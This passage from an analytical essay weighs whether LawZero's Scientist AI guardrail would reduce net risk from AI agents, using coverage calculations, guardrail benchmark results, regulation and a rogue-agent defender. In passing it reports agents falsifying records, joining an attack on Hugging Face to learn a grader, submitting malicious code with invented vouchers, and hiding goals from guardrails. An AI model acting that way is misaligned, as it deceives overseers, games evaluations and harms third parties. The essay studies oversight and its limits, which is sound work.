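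Each agent's guardrail used the same model as the agent, so it met Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the agent it guards. The predictions were still unreliable. The models often missed risky actions, and they were worse at predicting violations several steps ahead, when accuracy would matter most for preventing catastrophe. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the predictions, agents could still become safer, so part of the benefit may come from making an agent reconsider, whatever the prediction is.

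The guardrail also had to be able to block actions. When the agents could ask for a prediction but were free to ignore it, two of the four became less safe on the computer tasks. They usually changed their action after reading a prediction, but the new action was safer at most a fifth of the time.

*OSGuard* (2026) tests whether guardrails can correctly classify single actions by computer-using agents. The most balanced model scored 0.76 for recognizing unsafe actions, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A guardrail using Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, classified 60% of all actions correctly, and 57% in a set of explicitly unsafe proposals.

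None of these models was trained the way Scientist AI would be, and a Predictor that came close to the exact probabilities should do much better. Given these results, though, it is optimistic to assume that a first version would halve the risk from the agents it guards.

### Which agents would have one

LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere to build LawZero's method into their models, but has no agreement to do so. Saine also describes other possible routes, including a new model that would compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

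The customer could also install the guardrail. According to Be Giant, LawZero wants to give control to the people who use and deploy AI rather than the few companies that build it. A bank could then put the guardrail on an agent it bought from a developer that took little interest in safety.

A guardrail restrains only agents whose owners install it. A careful bank would probably want one, while a developer in a hurry might decide it costs too much and blocks too many useful actions. Somebody who wanted an agent to do harm would have no reason to install one. The guardrail is therefore most likely to be missing from the most dangerous agents.

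Even a careful company may leave gaps. The OpenAI agents that falsified their records were being tested, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. A guardrail sold only with finished products would have missed this. In another 2026 test, Britain's AI Security Institute ran agents without some of the usual safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. One agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to vouch for it.

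A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let dangerous agents carry a 2% risk of disaster each year, or about 10% over the five years before somebody finds a better solution. The guardrail halves the risk from the agents it covers, but the Predictor also helps rivals build dangerous agents three months sooner, which makes 5.25 years of exposure. All these numbers are invented. The total risk is

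2% × 5.25 × (1 − coverage × 0.5),

where coverage is the fraction of the risk that comes from agents with the guardrail. If coverage is 60%, the total is about 7.4%, so Scientist AI has made the world safer. If coverage is 10%, the total is about 10%, and the benefit is gone.

Coverage here means the fraction of the risk covered, which can be very different from the fraction of developers. If eight careful developers each account for 5% of the risk and two reckless ones for 30% each, persuading all eight careful ones to use the guardrail covers only 40% of the risk.

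The coverage needed to break even depends on how much time rivals gain and how well the guardrail works:

| Dangerous agents arrive sooner by | Coverage needed if the guardrail halves the risk | Coverage needed if it removes a quarter of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 10% | 19% |
| 6 months | 18% | 36% |
| 12 months | 33% | 67% |

These figures would be the same if the yearly risk were 1% or 4%, because changing it affects the benefit and the harm equally. But they assume that Scientist AI doesn't change when the dangerous period ends. If it also brought the better solution forward by as much time as it saved rivals, the exposure would still be five years, and any coverage would be a gain.

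Companies already use other safeguards, so Scientist AI should get credit only for preventing harm that those would have missed. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told Patriquin that his team would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that LawZero's product was "only 10 per cent better" and nobody bought it. That would be good for the world but would weaken this reply to the dual-use objection. A guardrail that removed only 10% of the remaining risk would need 48% coverage to make up for three months.

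### Requiring guardrails by law

A government could require a guardrail on every powerful agent that companies sell or run in its territory. In the example, a law that raised coverage from 10% to 60% would lower the total risk from about 10% to 7.4%. It would also remove one reason for careful companies not to use a guardrail, since their competitors would face the same costs and delays.

In September 2026 Bengio said the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). The next month he joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Their letter also asked for AI security breaches to be made public. That could help a regulator find out which guardrails fail because,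 as Lu and Bengio point out, no single organisation or country sees enough failures and near misses to notice every new risk.

A law requiring guardrails would work best for agents that companies run as a service, because an inspector could check whether the guardrail is switched on. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately could ignore the law, and so could a government that wanted an unrestricted agent for its army. A cloud company could refuse to run unguarded agents, but it would have to inspect its customers' programs closely enough to recognize an agent.

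Regulators would also need a standard for what counts as a guardrail. A law that only required companies to have one would encourage them to buy the cheapest and set its threshold so high that it almost never blocked anything. A better law would require the guardrail to catch a certain share of dangerous actions in tests that the company hadn't seen. Any guardrail that passed would be legal, whether or not it used Scientist AI, so the law could prevent many disasters even if LawZero never finished the Predictor. The law's benefits therefore don't all count in Scientist AI's favour.

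### Whether guardrails would sell more agents

Many companies hesitate to use agents because they don't trust them. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at the accounting firm KPMG in Canada, told him that people trust a bridge because of the engineers and inspectors behind it, and that AI has no equivalent yet. Forde thinks it is rational to withhold trust until it does.

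A good guardrail might supply some of that trust, and companies would then buy more agents. A March 2026 RAND Corporation report, which Patriquin cites, suggests that spending on trust and security could pay for itself partly by encouraging adoption. Guardrails could therefore increase the number of agents in use as well as make each one safer.

In the example with 60% coverage, agents with the guardrail account for 3.15 percentage points of the total risk and unguarded agents for 4.2. If risk rises in proportion to the number of agents, the guardrail's benefit disappears once companies run about 1.8 times as many guarded agents as they otherwise would. Growth of that size wouldn't be surprising for a new technology, but the guardrail would cause only part of it.

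Some of the additional guarded agents would replace unguarded ones, which would reduce the risk. Insurers could speed this up without a new law, at least among companies that want insurance, by refusing to cover agents that lack an approved guardrail. Demand for trust could therefore raise both the number of agents and the fraction that have guardrails, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

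The outcome also depends on whether customers trust the guardrail more than it deserves. A bank that knows its guardrail misses a third of dangerous actions will keep its agent away from important accounts. If the bank instead believes the agent is safe because a famous lab made the guardrail, it may give the agent access to everything.

### An agent built from Scientist AI

Guardrails also have a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models could produce harm that no efficient outside filter would reliably detect. They also ask why anyone would run an untrusted AI if a trusted one is as capable and probably costs about as much to run.

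One answer is that checking an action takes less work than finding one, since a guardrail assesses only the action the agent proposes. The agent may also have learned skills through practice that the Predictor lacks. Companies have already built their agents, so they may prefer to add a guardrail rather than start again.

Bengio and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They accept that an untrusted agent might hide its goals from a guardrail. This is one reason to start instead from their guarded agent, a Scientist AI turned into an agent with guardrails against harm and loopholes.

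An inspector could find this agent's goal by reading the program around the Predictor, while a conventional agent may have acquired other goals in training that nobody wrote down.

The loophole guardrail would reject questions that start from impossible or extremely unlikely assumptions. The probability of harm given an assumption X is

P(harm | X) = P(harm and X) / P(X).

If X is impossible, the probability of harm given X is zero divided by zero, and any answer is consistent with the training. The problem is almost as bad when X is very unlikely. If P(X) is one in a billion and P(harm and X) is half that, the correct answer is 50%, but an error of about one in two billion in P(harm and X) could lower the answer to 1%. An agent with a difficult goal and strict safety rules might find a plan that looked safe only because of an error like this.

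If a guarded agent worked as well as other agents, customers might choose it over a more dangerous one. More of the agents in use would then be guarded, without anyone having to install an add-on guardrail. A guarded agent would also give companies an alternative to training agents in ways that produce hidden goals.

The drawback is that LawZero would itself carry out the conversion that the dual-use objection warns about, and would have to solve the problems that make a crude conversion slow and unreliable. Anyone who obtained the finished agent could remove the guardrail and keep those solutions. LawZero could try to prevent this by offering the agent only as a service, but other developers would still learn from the agent's success that the approach works.

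The balance also depends on when LawZero builds the guarded agent. If other companies' agents are already better than anything a thief could make from it, releasing it adds little danger. But it might also attract few customers, who could get a more capable agent elsewhere. An agent good enough to replace its competitors would be much more useful for safety, but thieves would also have much more reason to steal it.

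### Defence against a rogue agent

A guardrail can't stop an agent that doesn't have one, but another agent might. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which could defend against agents without guardrails.

Of the proponents' arguments about guarding against agents, this one deals most directly with developers who refuse to install a guardrail. In the example, with guardrail coverage of only 10%, a defender that prevented a third of the disasters from unguarded agents would reduce the total risk from about 10% to 6.8%. That is lower than the 7.4% risk with 60% coverage and no defender.

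However, an attacker often has the easier job. A defender may have to protect every hospital and power station in a country, while a rogue agent needs to find only one vulnerable target. Unlike the rogue agent, the defender would probably also have a guardrail, which takes time to check each action and sometimes blocks one that would have worked.

The defender's guardrail would have to account for the danger of doing nothing. Shutting down part of an electricity grid might be the only way to stop an attack, but a guardrail would block this step if it counted only the harm from the shutdown. LawZero's newer rule for releasing answers compares the harm with and without the answer, and a guardrail that applied the same comparison to actions could permit the shutdown. It would also have to distinguish a real attack from an ordinary fault, because otherwise the defender could cause a blackout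 when there was no attack.

People would also have to give the defender a lot of power before an attack began. It might need access to other people's computers and permission to act before anyone could approve its actions. Whoever controlled it could use the same power against a political opponent or another country. A rival government might respond by building its own superintelligent agent with fewer safeguards.

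The defender helps only if it is ready before the rogue agent, and research on how to build it could help rivals in the meantime. If nobody can make a superintelligent agent safe, Scientist AI could still have led to a rogue agent sooner, and there would be no safe agent to stop it.
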